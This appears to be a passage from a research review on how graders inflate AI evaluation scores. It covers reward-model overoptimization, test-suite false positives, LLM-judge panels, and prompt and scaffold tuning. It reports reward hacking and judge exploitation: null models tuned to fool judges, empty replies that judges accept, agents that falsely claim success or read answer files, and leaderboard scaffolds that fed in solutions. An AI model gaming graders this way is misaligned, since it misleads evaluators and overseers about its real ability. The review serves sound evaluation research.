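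In both formulas, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first and β sets how fast the gain erodes. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Because KL grows with the logarithm of N, the gain declines slowly as N increases. If the peak comes at 100 samples, then according to the formula an evaluator who draws 1,000 samples still gets 92% of the largest possible gain, and one who draws 10,000 gets 74%. The gain would vanish only at about five million samples, far more than the researchers tested. The proxy's score grows roughly in proportion to d, so it would rise by about half between 100 and 10,000 samples. An evaluator who draws somewhat too many samples therefore loses little quality but reports a much more inflated score.

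The researchers attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart, as selection reached answers unlike those in the proxies' training data.

Larger proxies held up better under selection. As proxy size increased, β fell smoothly and selection achieved higher gold scores. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fits every proxy size, so a smaller β makes the gold score peak higher and later. More training data also helped, but only past a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance at predicting the gold model's labels. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made almost no difference, but training on 8,000 different comparisons produced a clear improvement.

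Making the language model larger did not make selection more harmful. The 6-billion-parameter model gained less from best-of-N than the 1.2-billion-parameter model because its ordinary answers were already better. But the gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The researchers tried only these two sizes.

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much messier. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" out of 10 answers. Out of 100, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, which the gold model scored lower. Out of 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored above the sponge.

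The usual answer to that riddle is a sponge, so the gold model seems to have got it wrong. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from what people want. The paper names this as its main limitation and adds that reward models' errors may be correlated. The proxies had the same type of network as the gold model and were trained on its judgements, so they may have picked up some of its mistakes. The experiment could therefore count an answer as a real improvement when only reward models would rate it highly. The fall might have come earlier if the answers had been measured against careful human judgement.

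### How far more training data helps

Aouad and colleagues repeated the design with newer and larger models to test their theory that the achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their gold standard was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons of answers to questions from a public chatbot-comparison site. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the largest average gold gain that each proxy achieved at any N.

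The peak gains fit a straight line in √(log M) very well, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this line accounts for 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80% for a line in √M and 57% for a line in M. However, a line in log M accounts for 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fits the smallest proxy slightly better than the predicted √(log M). The square root fits better by a statistically significant margin only for the larger proxies trained on clean labels. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that returns to data diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. As M rises 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6.

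Adding noise that reversed about a third of the preference labels loosened the fit somewhat, but the trend remained. Replacing best-of-N with a weighting that approximates reinforcement learning made little difference. The theory assumes that gold scores are normally distributed, but they were skewed towards low values for all four prompts that the researchers examined.

Proxies with more data also trained for more steps, so some of the apparent benefit of more data may come from the extra steps. Each proxy trained on its data once, in batches of 600, so the one with the least data took one step and the one with the most took 500. The four-pass test in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* suggests that extra steps alone do little, but it used different models and started from 2,000 comparisons.

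The fitted law also describes only the peak of each best-of-N curve. Aouad and colleagues plot gold and proxy gains against N for proxies trained on 600, 4,800, 38,400 and 300,000 comparisons, but they fit no formula to the part after the peak. They found each peak from the gold scores. The law therefore gives the best result the search could reach, and an evaluator who has only the proxy may do worse because they would not know where to stop.

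### Whether hedged selection helps

Khalaf and colleagues tested whether relying less heavily on the grader's scores could avoid the fall in true score. Their hedged version of best-of-N draws N samples and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score), where the score is the grader's. At λ = 0 the choice ignores the grader, and at very large λ it becomes ordinary best-of-N. They tune λ on a set of outputs with both proxy and true scores, by finding the point where more reliance on the proxy stops raising the true score. The same procedure can be used to choose N for ordinary best-of-N.

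In the first test, the researchers built a grader with a known flaw. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and set each response's true score equal to the grader's score, except among the top scorers, where the true score fell as the grader's score rose. When the flaw covered the top 5% of responses, hedged selection achieved a true score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N from roughly N = 50 onwards. At N = 50, the response with the highest grader score has a 92% chance of being in the flawed region.

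The second test used trained proxies with 44 million parameters and, as the gold standard, a larger reward model trained on human preferences. The language model wrote 12,600 responses to each prompt. In runs where the gold score rose and then fell, tuning found the peak, and hedged selection reached the peak score without the later decline. Where a proxy conflicted with the gold model throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which amounts to random selection.

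Hedging therefore works when it is calibrated, but this requires true scores, which the evaluator lacks. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a stronger model or an LLM judge, but then the result is only as good as that judge. The tuning procedure also assumes that true success has at most one peak, which does not hold for some graders. The larger problem for an evaluator is that although hedging may select a better output, the reported score still comes from the faulty grader.

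### Test suites as graders

For computer programs, a larger set of tests can serve as the gold standard instead of another model. HumanEval and MBPP are benchmarks of short programming problems, each with a few tests. Other researchers later added many more tests to the same problems because the original ones missed bugs. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the original tests as the grader and the extended tests as the gold standard. They collected at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem from models of widely varying ability, and checked which of the programs that passed the original tests also passed the extended ones.

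The wrong programs that passed the original tests usually contained ordinary bugs. In one problem, the task was to return the positive numbers in a list. One wrong program also converted each number to an integer, but it passed because the original tests used only lists of integers. Other programs failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs.

The extended tests also had faults. On 28 MBPP problems, every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, whichever model wrote it, mainly because the checking code crashed on very large numbers. On another 29 MBPP problems and 14 HumanEval problems, some programs passed the extended tests but failed the original ones. Stroebl and colleagues excluded all of these problems. If the remaining tests still miss some bugs, true success is lower than the study reports.

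The main finding is that weaker models had lower precision, meaning that a larger share of their passing programs were wrong. Precision limits how often a submitted program can be right. For several weaker models, this limit was below the share of problems that GPT-4o, then a leading model, solved in one attempt, so no amount of resampling against these tests would let them match it. Much of the gap between weak and strong models came from problems with poor tests, which were common. On 70 of 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of 321 MBPP problems, more than 10% of the passing programs were wrong.

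This limit depends on the tests. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs for CodeContests, a set of competition problems, with the tests visible to contestants as the grader and all the tests as the gold standard. The visible tests rarely accepted a wrong program, and true success kept rising with the sampling budget. A plan limited to the equivalent of four small-model samples per problem had 2.9% true success, and one limited to 256 had 15.3%. Most problems had a false positive rate of zero, but a few had a high one.

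### The best number of attempts when errors are costly

A program that passes its tests but contains a hidden bug can be worse than no program. Stroebl and colleagues assigned a value of 1 to a correct program, 0 to no program, and a penalty to an incorrect program that passed the tests. They then replayed their HumanEval samples in 1,000 random orders, stopping at the first program that passed. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero attempts.

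The reason is that the problems left after a few rejections are mostly hard ones. In a simplified model that the researchers fitted to Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of problems are easy, and Llama solves them 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of wrong ones. These figures give the following chances that the search ends at each attempt.

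| Attempt | Ends with a right program | Ends with a wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| First | 56% | 11% |
| Second | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| Third | 2.8% | 3.9% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the evaluator should stop after two attempts. Each further attempt still raises the share of problems with a right program, but it lowers the net value because it turns "no answer" into a wrong answer more often than into a right one.

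As attempts increased, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models. Many more attempts were therefore worthwhile for those models when wrong programs did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive explanation for the difference. The small optimal numbers of attempts are specific to the models, tests and error penalties studied, so they don't support five attempts as a general rule.

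### Two error rates that move in opposite directions

Iyengar seems to contradict this work, finding that stronger models have a *higher* false positive rate in the HumanEval samples that Stroebl and colleagues released. The average chance that a wrong program passes the original tests ranges from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Ranking 17 models by this rate gives almost the same order as ranking them by ability.

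The two papers use "false positive rate" for different things. Stroebl and colleagues mean the share of *passing* programs that are wrong, which is one minus precision. Iyengar means the share of *wrong* programs that pass, which is how this reference uses the term. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time, a strong one is right 90% of the time, and right programs always pass. (These success rates are invented; the rates at which wrong programs pass are Iyengar's.)

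| Out of 1,000 programs | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Right programs, all of which pass | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong programs | 900 | 100 |
| Wrong programs that pass | 14 | 31 |
| Share of wrong programs that pass | 1.5% | 31% |
| Share of passing programs that are wrong | 12% | 3% |

The strong model's mistakes are harder to catch, probably because they are near misses that fail only on unusual inputs, while many of a weak model's wrong programs fail immediately. But the strong model makes so few mistakes that its passing programs are more trustworthy.

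The relevant rate depends on the task. On problems that the strong model usually solves, its precision is high. On a problem it can't solve, every accepted program is wrong, so only Iyengar's rate matters. If Iyengar's rates were the same for every problem, ten attempts at an impossible one would produce at least one false success 98% of the time for the strong model and 14% for the weak one. Real rates vary between problems, so these figures are only illustrative. Still, evaluators often test the strongest models on tasks at the edge of their ability, where a fixed test suite that worked well for earlier models may be much less reliable.

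The problem seems easier to fix for reward models than for pass-or-fail tests, which have no pass mark to adjust. Iyengar compared wrong answers from two Llama models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 reward models accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the pass mark so that each model's right answers passed 90% of the time, because the larger model's answers had received higher scores overall.

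### Majority votes and panels of judges

When no tests exist, an evaluator can take a majority vote, choosing the most common answer among the model's samples. Iyengar examined this using 10,000 samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each of 128 competition problems from MATH, the larger benchmark that MATH-500 comes from. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer among the samples, reached 98%, but the accuracy of the majority vote stayed near 43%. More samples identify the most common answer more reliably, but that answer is wrong on more than half of these problems.

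Asking several LLM judges about each answer has a similar weakness. Iyengar used published verdicts from eight different judges on answers to MATH-500. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six judges. On average, a judge accepted about half of the wrong answers. If the judges had erred independently at that rate, only about 15% of the wrong answers would have been accepted by six or more. Using different judges was not enough to make their errors independent.

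Iyengar then compared the verdict of one randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine such verdicts, on MATH-500 and on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions.

| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Change in acceptance of right answers | up 2.6% | up 7% |
| Change in acceptance of wrong answers | up 5.2% | down 25% |
| Effect on precision | fell on 61% of problems | rose on 86% of problems |
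| Average precision, one verdict | 71.7% | 56.9% |
| Average precision, nine verdicts | 71.8% | 63.8% |
| Change in true success | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 points at N = 4, +4.8 at N = 64 |

The first two rows show relative changes. On MATH-500, for example, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 50.7% to 53.4%. Many wrong MATH-500 answers were accepted by most of the judges, so voting helped wrong answers as much as right ones. On GPQA, wrong answers were more often accepted by only a minority of judges, so the vote rejected them.

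Whether extra judges are worth using therefore depends on the benchmark. An evaluator can't tell from how often the judges agree, since they agreed on many wrong answers on MATH-500. Results also varied by benchmark for a method that combined the scores of many graders. Its top-scoring answers were right 86 to 93% of the time on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA they were right only about 43% of the time, worse than with a single verdict.

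### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

The judges in those experiments had to decide whether an answer was right. A program can instead compare the final answer with the known one, but this check ignores the model's reasoning. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) count an output as a false positive if the final answer is right but the reasoning is seriously flawed. Human annotators read the solutions step by step, looking for misused theorems, invented assumptions, calculation errors and missing steps. The researchers also tried using language models, including GPT-4o, as annotators, but they were poor at finding the flaws.

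The tests covered Llama models and models specialised in mathematics, on problems from high-school competitions up to olympiad level. The researchers tried best-of-N, a vote weighted by a reward model's scores, and two methods that search through partial solutions. With every method, accuracy generally rose with N, whether measured by the automatic check or by the annotators. The automatic figure stayed higher throughout, so a larger N did not remove the inflation.

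The reward model that chose the winner in best-of-N had no access to the reference answer, so the search was not directly selecting for errors in the answer check. Pass@N uses the answer check itself as the selector, because it counts a problem as solved if *any* of the N final answers matches. As expected, pass@N was more inflated. It was far above best-of-N according to the automatic check, but only somewhat above it according to the annotators. Much of the apparent room for improvement consisted of correct final answers without sound solutions.

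False positives were more common on harder problems, as with software tests. But model size predicted how common they were less reliably than it did for programs. A specialised model with 1.5 billion parameters had a smaller share of false positives than a general Llama model with 70 billion, which more often skipped steps or made logical errors.

A right answer with bad reasoning is still useful to someone who needs only the number, but it shouldn't count if the evaluation is meant to show that the model can solve similar problems. The annotators also counted missing steps as a flaw, so some false positives may be correct solutions with too little explanation. The human checks covered only 90 to 100 problems per benchmark, and the study did not include models trained to reason at length before answering, which are now standard.

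### How the curves compare

| Study | Grader | Gold standard | True success as N grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* | Small reward models | Larger reward model | Rises, then falls |
| Khalaf and colleagues | Small reward models | Larger reward model | Rises, then falls in some runs |
| Stroebl and colleagues | Original software tests | Extended tests | Rises towards a limit |
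| Iyengar | Majority vote on MATH | Known answers | Stays near 43% |
| Wang and colleagues | Reward model selects, answer check grades | Human reading | Rises, but stays below measured success |

The shape of the true-success curve seems to depend more on the kind of grader than on the subject. True success fell only with graders that rank outputs. That fits the theory, since a pass-or-fail grader gives every accepted output the same score. Tasks with no checkable answer, such as the laboratory plans, often get a grader that ranks, so true success can fall on them.

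It is unknown how soon true success would start to fall with today's LLM judges, because the experiments that found a fall used far smaller reward models. Larger reward models did better, which suggests that true success would keep rising for longer with a modern judge, but none of these experiments located the peak for one. Even short extrapolations can fail. Iyengar forecast how often a coding agent's top-scoring attempt, among at most 16, would succeed. The forecast was 5 points too high when it used the observed tails of the score distribution and 7 points too low when it assumed normal tails.

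Shared errors are more likely to carry over to laboratory plans. The judges accepted half of the wrong mathematics answers, even though a judge can check an answer by working through the problem. They seem unlikely to do better on a laboratory plan, where they can't test whether a step works. Adding judges would help only if different judges accepted different bad plans, and finding that out requires experts to label some of the plans.

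These experiments mostly draw more samples from fixed prompts. Evaluators also rewrite the prompt and rebuild the scaffold, sometimes after seeing what the grader rewarded, so the measured gaps between graded and true success come from a less intensive search than many real evaluations use.

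## Experiments and audits on prompts and scaffolds fitted to a grader

To tune a prompt, an evaluator usually writes one, runs the model on a batch of tasks, reads the grader's scores, then changes the prompt and repeats the process, keeping the highest-scoring version so far. The same process works for scaffolds, and software can run it unattended, with one language model proposing changes and another grading the results.

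Revising a prompt over repeated rounds of grading is a much stronger search than drawing independent samples, because each round builds on what raised the score in the last one. Suppose a judge's score for a laboratory plan depends on ten features of its presentation, such as length, headings and tone, and each feature has four possible settings, one of which scores highest. A prompt with random settings gets all ten right about once in a million tries. An evaluator who changes one feature at a time, and keeps every change that raises the score, needs at most 31 tries. Picking the best of 31 random prompts shifts the distribution of prompts by a KL divergence of at most 2.5 nats, while changing one feature at a time shifts it by 13.9.

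An actual loop is slower than this because real scores are noisy and features interact, although many judges also give explanations that can help the evaluator decide what to change next. The loop finds real improvements just as efficiently. If those ten features made the plans work, the same 31 tries would be excellent elicitation. The useful studies therefore check the tuned result against something other than the grader used to tune it.

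### A constant answer tuned to its judge

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) removed ability from the experiment by building "null models", programs that return the same text whatever the question. They submitted these to AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answer to each of 805 instructions with one from a reference model. A human judge would never prefer the null model's answer.

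The first attempts were texts arguing that they deserved a high mark, and the judge preferred these less than 1% of the time. A handwritten text that confused the judge about which answers it was comparing won 76.8% of comparisons after the benchmark's correction for answer length. The final version added an opening tuned by a program, which made small random changes, queried the judge, and kept whichever version made the judge likeliest to pick the null model. This raised the win rate to 86.5%, when the best verified real model had 57.5%. The length correction, meant to stop long answers from winning unfairly, helped the null model because its text was short. Without the correction, its win rate was 76.9%.

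The researchers repeated the experiment with two Llama 3 models as judges.

| Judge | Hand-written text | After tuning with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.8% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.9% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.4% | 95.1% |

Nearly all of the success against the Llama judges came from feedback. The search could start from a win rate near zero because it used the judge's probability of preferring the text, which can improve long before the verdict changes. An evaluator who sees only accept or reject has less information to guide the search.

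The program tuned the opening on ten or fewer public instructions, none of them from the benchmark, and it still worked on all 805 benchmark instructions. Keeping the test tasks secret, the usual protection against overfitting, did little here because the search had fitted the opening to the judge, which stayed the same.

Ordinary validation against human preferences would not have caught the problem either. On one set of preferences, Llama 3 70B agreed with the majority of annotators 68.8% of the time, about as often as GPT-4 (69.2%) and more often than individual humans did (65.7%).

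Zheng and colleagues also tried two defences. They first kept the judge's real instructions secret and published only paraphrases, but a text tuned on the paraphrases still had a 92.1% win rate when the Llama 3 8B judge used its original instructions. They also tried a filter for unnatural text, set so that it would never reject the reference model's answers, but the hand-written text passed it.

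These researchers were trying to cheat, and no evaluator doing honest elicitation would submit such a text. Feedback also had limits, since a tuned string without the hand-written part failed against GPT-4. The experiment is best read as showing how high a score can go with no ability behind it, not how much ordinary prompt tuning inflates a result. The judges are also several generations old.

### Empty answers and confident failures

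Later judges resist the crudest tricks better, but unevenly. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across the problem by accident while training a model with an LLM judge as the source of reward. The model collapsed into writing only a few words that announced a solution without giving one, and the judge kept accepting them. Training pushed the model toward this output because it was the easiest way to earn reward.

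The researchers then tested ten replies with no content on a range of judges. Each reply was a punctuation mark, a blank or a stock opening phrase. Each judge had the correct answer and only had to decide whether the reply matched it. The false positive rates below are for a set of questions from many subjects.

| Judge | Average over ten replies | Worst reply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66% | 80% |
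| Qwen2.5-72B | 51% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 29% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Retrained 7B judge | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last row shows the researchers' fix. They took 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong, and added them to a judge's training data. The retrained judge still agreed closely with human graders on normal answers. Zhao and colleagues describe their retrained judges' false positive rates as near zero, which slightly overstates the result, because a larger version accepted some of the empty replies about 5% of the time on a second set of open-domain questions. o1 also did worse on that set, accepting one stock phrase 11% of the time.

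Simpler fixes helped less. Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several readings, did not reliably help and sometimes made things worse. Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped a lot, perhaps because a judge that sees the question tends to solve it and credit the reply with the judge's own solution. This fix requires a reference answer, so it can't be used for tasks like the laboratory plans.

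In broader tests, *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) also found that judges are still vulnerable to attack, including a commercial evaluation platform run by Alibaba. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a benchmark of 15 attacks and 7 defences on 12 models, which found that changing only the prompt template can shift a judge's robustness by up to 40 percentage points. The most effective defences were scrambling how the judge's input is split into tokens, which makes the judge worse at judging normal answers, and running a second model as a detector, which is expensive.

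Failures that look like successes are a more serious problem than obvious failures such as blank answers, because a search can select for them without anyone noticing. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could tell agents that had completed a task from agents that only appeared to have done so. It measured this with AUROC, the probability that a judge correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair of one real and one apparent success, where 0.5 is chance. On tau2-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, five judge models with five kinds of instructions never exceeded 0.65, even when given the full specification of the correct outcome. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps and write no closing message, GPT-4o reached 0.537 at best, although its instructions included a checklist describing the telltale pattern.

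Judges also usually rated an agent that admitted failure as a worse failure than one that failed but claimed success (AUROC between 0.18 and 0.30). If an evaluator used judges like these to compare two prompts that were equally good at the task, and only one told the agent to end with a firm statement that the work is complete, that prompt would probably score higher.

### Tuned prompts under a second measure

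The most direct way to measure how much a feedback loop inflates scores is to tune prompts against one grader and then score the results with a better one. Few researchers have done this with ordinary prompts, and their findings are less alarming than the null models would suggest.

Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, tuned prompts using only an LLM judge and then measured accuracy against known answers. In each round, a model answered the same questions with two different prompts, and the judge picked the better output. The program used past results to decide which prompts to compare next, and periodically rewrote the leading prompt to produce new candidates. On 16 reasoning tasks, mostly multiple-choice, the chosen prompt beat the plain question on 14 and lost on two. Some gains were large, such as from 77% to 94% on a task about who is telling the truth. Others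 were a point or two, well within the variation between runs.

The search worked better on tasks where the judge was more accurate. The researchers gave the program a fixed pool of 20 prompts and compared the LLM judge with a perfect one. With the perfect judge, the program found the best prompt by the fourth round. With the LLM judge, it reached about the second-best prompt on two tasks, but on a task about geometric shapes its choice stayed between sixth and eighth. On that task, when two answers differed, the LLM judge picked the right one only slightly more often than chance. Selecting prompts by labelled accuracy instead would have gained another 11.4 points. Replacing the judge with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, helped considerably.

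In these results, a faulty grader mostly made the search useless but not harmful. But the answers were short and had a definite correct version, so a prompt could do little to raise its score through presentation. For open-ended questions, Wu and colleagues used the same Llama model to tune the prompts and to give the final scores, though it had access to reference answers for the final scoring. They report that the gains persisted when models from other families did the judging.

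Law exams leave more room for presentation. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, tuned prompts for essay questions from Swiss universities. In each of six rounds, a program collected answers that scored worse than before, had a model explain what was wrong with them, and edited the prompt accordingly. One set of prompts was tuned on scores from a lenient judge (Qwen3-32B) and another on scores from a strict judge (DeepSeek-V3). Each judge then marked the answers that both sets produced for 2,541 new questions. The table shows gains over the benchmark's original prompt, in points out of 100.

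| Model answering | Tuned on lenient, marked by lenient | Tuned on lenient, marked by strict | Tuned on strict, marked by strict | Tuned on strict, marked by lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +5.5 | +7.2 | +3.4 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.2 | +3.5 | +2.8 | +1.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +6.5 | +3.9 | +4.7 | +3.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | +6.7 | +12.1 | +6.0 | +5.8 |

Every gain persisted at least partly when the judge changed. Prompts tuned on the strict judge kept about three-quarters of their gain on average, and Elganayni and colleagues attribute the loss to overfitting. Those prompts had picked up instructions about particular statutes from the tuning questions, along with some invented legal jargon. The lenient judge's comments led to general advice on structuring an answer, which carried over better to the other judge.

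Overfitting may not be the whole explanation. For three of the four models, the prompt tuned on the lenient judge outscored the prompt tuned on the strict judge when the strict judge graded both. So the strict judge's comments may have produced worse prompts. Each search used a single random seed, which makes it hard to tell.

They also tuned one model's prompt against the lowest mark from a panel of three judges. The tuned prompt scored 0.8 points higher with the panel, 1.0 higher with the lenient judge and 0.8 lower with the strict one, all differences small enough to be noise. A panel's lowest mark may be harder to inflate, or it may be a poor guide to improving a prompt.

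The second judge's scores make it unlikely that these gains were all due to one judge's quirks. They can't show that the legal analysis improved, because both judges may give higher scores to well-organised essays whether or not the analysis is sound, and no lawyer marked the tuned answers.

How much ordinary tuning inflates scores on open-ended tasks is largely a guess. Wu and colleagues had true answers, but mostly for multiple-choice questions. Elganayni and colleagues had open-ended answers but no human marks, and neither group varied the scaffold. Researchers could settle the question by tuning prompts and scaffolds against an LLM judge for many rounds, then having experts mark outputs from every round without knowing which round each came from.

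### A loop in daily use

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of automated prompt improvement inside a company on ten sets of tasks, nine in legal and commercial document review and one in code quality. Each set had between 9 and 100 cases.

In one incident that closely matches the theory, a judge compared the agent's explanation for flagging a contract clause with a human reviewer's explanation. The optimizer detected that the judge gave heavy weight to certain standard terms, and it rewrote the prompt so that every explanation opened with a block of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, which would look like successful elicitation on a dashboard, but the agent's precision in finding defects didn't change.

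Other failures came from the data and software around the judge. A data-processing bug had mislabelled some contracts that lacked required tax clauses as compliant, so the optimizer deleted the correct tax rules from the prompt to match the labels. In another case, an optimizer tuning a judge to match reference scores on code quality replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The software then couldn't read the judge's output and silently recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. Because the reference scores were mostly near 3, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The program promoted the placeholder as the winning rubric, and a person later caught the mistake.

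In early runs, agents could also read files from previous evaluations that held the expected answers. On one set of 47 contract cases, an agent passed 100% with file access and 68.1% without it. The agent's pass on one badly written case revealed the problem, because the expected answer was that a full stop violated the contract, and no honest analysis would conclude that.

Wahi concludes that an LLM judge should only advise. In the system he now uses, the model that proposes a change cannot apply it, and simple mechanical checks can reject a change the judge has approved. The checks limit the size of an edit, scan for instructions to read files, confirm that the output can still be parsed, and undo any change that lowers the pass rate. Over about fifty rounds, they blocked or reversed 13 changes.

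I find the diagnosis more convincing than the proposed checks. None of them would obviously stop the block of standard terms, a small, permitted edit that raised the pass rate. Held-out cases might not stop it either, because the same judge marks them. Wahi's best evidence that the new system's gains are real comes from a set of 100 contracts, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 used for tuning and by 10.5 points, or two contracts, on the 19 held out.

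### Correcting the judge's rubric

If the judge is unreliable, an evaluator might tune it instead. Wahi tried this over six rounds on the code-quality task. The judge rated 54 code directories from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared its ratings with reference scores.

| Round | Change to the judge | Exact agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 of 54 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions to reduce leniency | 24 | 0.69 |
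| 3 | Score caps for one kind of memory leak | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for another kind of leak | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Four rounds of better instructions did not improve the judge's results. The only improvement came from making the judge write its explanation before its score, with no change to the rubric's wording. Wahi infers that a judge has to follow the required writing order even though it can ignore advice. That may be right, but the evidence is thin. The final version matched only three more directories than the original did. Senior engineers had scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model calibrated to their scores had labelled the other 39, so most of the table measures agreement between two models, as Wahi openly acknowledges.

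The judge also overfitted to the small human-labelled set. One version matched the human labels exactly on 80% of the 15 directories used for tuning but on only 51.9% of all 54, which implies about 41% on the other 39.

*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) used better labels, taken from a program that checked the final state of the database after each agent run. Its method, RubricForge, first has a judge score these runs with a general-purpose rubric. A model then reads the cases the judge got wrong, together with the true outcomes, and rewrites the rubric to describe visible signs of success or failure. RubricForge keeps the rubric that agrees best with the outcomes on a separate set of runs. The judge then uses that rubric, unchanged, to score new runs without access to their outcomes.

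The resulting rubric for customer-service tasks from τ-bench had five criteria, including whether the agent had verified the order and whether its tool calls had returned errors. The researchers tested it on 62 new runs, 10 of which were real successes.

| | General rubric | Rubric fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures accepted | 9 of 52 (17.3%) | 6 of 52 (11.5%) |
| Real successes accepted | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
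| Precision | 18% | 25% |
| Measured success | 18% | 13% |
| True success | 16% | 16% |

In all three failures that the new rubric caught, the agent sounded sure of itself. In one, the booking tool returned an error about the payment amount, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. False passes fell from nine to six, a reduction of a third, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as "about half". On WebShop, a simulated online store, false passes barely changed, going from 23 to 22 out of 47 failures. The improvement in overall agreement on τ-bench was not statistically significant.

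The rest of the table is more discouraging, because the judge missed eight of the ten real successes with either rubric. Under the general rubric, false passes and missed successes nearly cancelled out, so the measured success rate was close to the true rate. The fitted rubric removed some false passes but recovered no missed successes, so the measured rate fell below the true rate. Rejecting every run would have been correct 84% of the time, more often than the judge was with either rubric.

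The judge had only 7 billion parameters, so a stronger one might do much better with the same method. The more important gap for evaluator search is that nobody tuned an agent against the new rubric. The researchers call it harder to fool, but they tested it on ordinary runs from two agent designs. A prompt that makes the agent confirm everything can still score well on a rubric that gives credit for confirming the request with the user.

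### Scaffolds that supply the answers

Searching over scaffolds can go wrong in more ways than searching over prompts, because a scaffold can carry files, alter settings and fetch outside material. Several cases have appeared on public leaderboards. In one, Stein and colleagues used an audit tool called Meerkat to find that the scaffold of ForgeCode, a Terminal-Bench 2.0 entry, was feeding answers to the model.

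Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since published their own account, the *leaderboard integrity update*, which lists four incidents. It distinguishes cheating, where a submitter alters the benchmark or gives the agent information about specific tasks, from reward hacking, where the model itself exploits a loophole.

| Submission | What happened | Developer's explanation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
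| OB-1, on the older Terminal-Bench 1.0 | Changed the time limits | Did not know this was cheating | Resubmitted |
| OB-1 | Stored encrypted solutions inside the agent program | Public apology | Removed |
| Pilot | Uploaded each task's test files with the agent | Accident in adapting internal testing code | Removed, invited to resubmit |
| ForgeCode | Instruction file contained solutions | None given | Affected runs scored as zero |

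Encrypted solutions are hard to explain as an accident. The Pilot case could well be accidental, because a developer comparing several builds of an agent will favour one that happens to include the test files.

The ForgeCode case is harder to classify because accounts of it differ. Stein and colleagues say the scaffold supplied answers to the model. The maintainers say the agent starts each task by writing its own instruction file, and that in several runs it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file. Terminal-Bench lists the case under cheating but applied the penalty for reward hacking, which is a zero for each affected run rather than removal. Where the answers came from matters to anyone who wants to reuse the scaffold. Cutting off internet access would fix the problem if the agent found them online, but not if a developer built them in.

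Scoring the affected runs as zero gives a lower bound on what a clean version would achieve, because it assumes that the agent would have failed all of those tasks without help. Stein and colleagues' corrected figure of 71.7% uses another submission's results on those tasks, and is a better estimate if the two scaffolds are about equally good.

Under the new rules, submitters must provide a full record of every successful run, and an AI judge will check those records for signs of reward hacking. This should catch copied answers, because the copying is visible in the records. The maintainers also plan to publish the judge so that developers can check their runs before submitting them. This is fair to honest developers, who can dispute a wrong accusation early, but it also gives everyone unlimited feedback from the grader that decides which runs count.

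## Human relabelling of successes reported by automated attack searches

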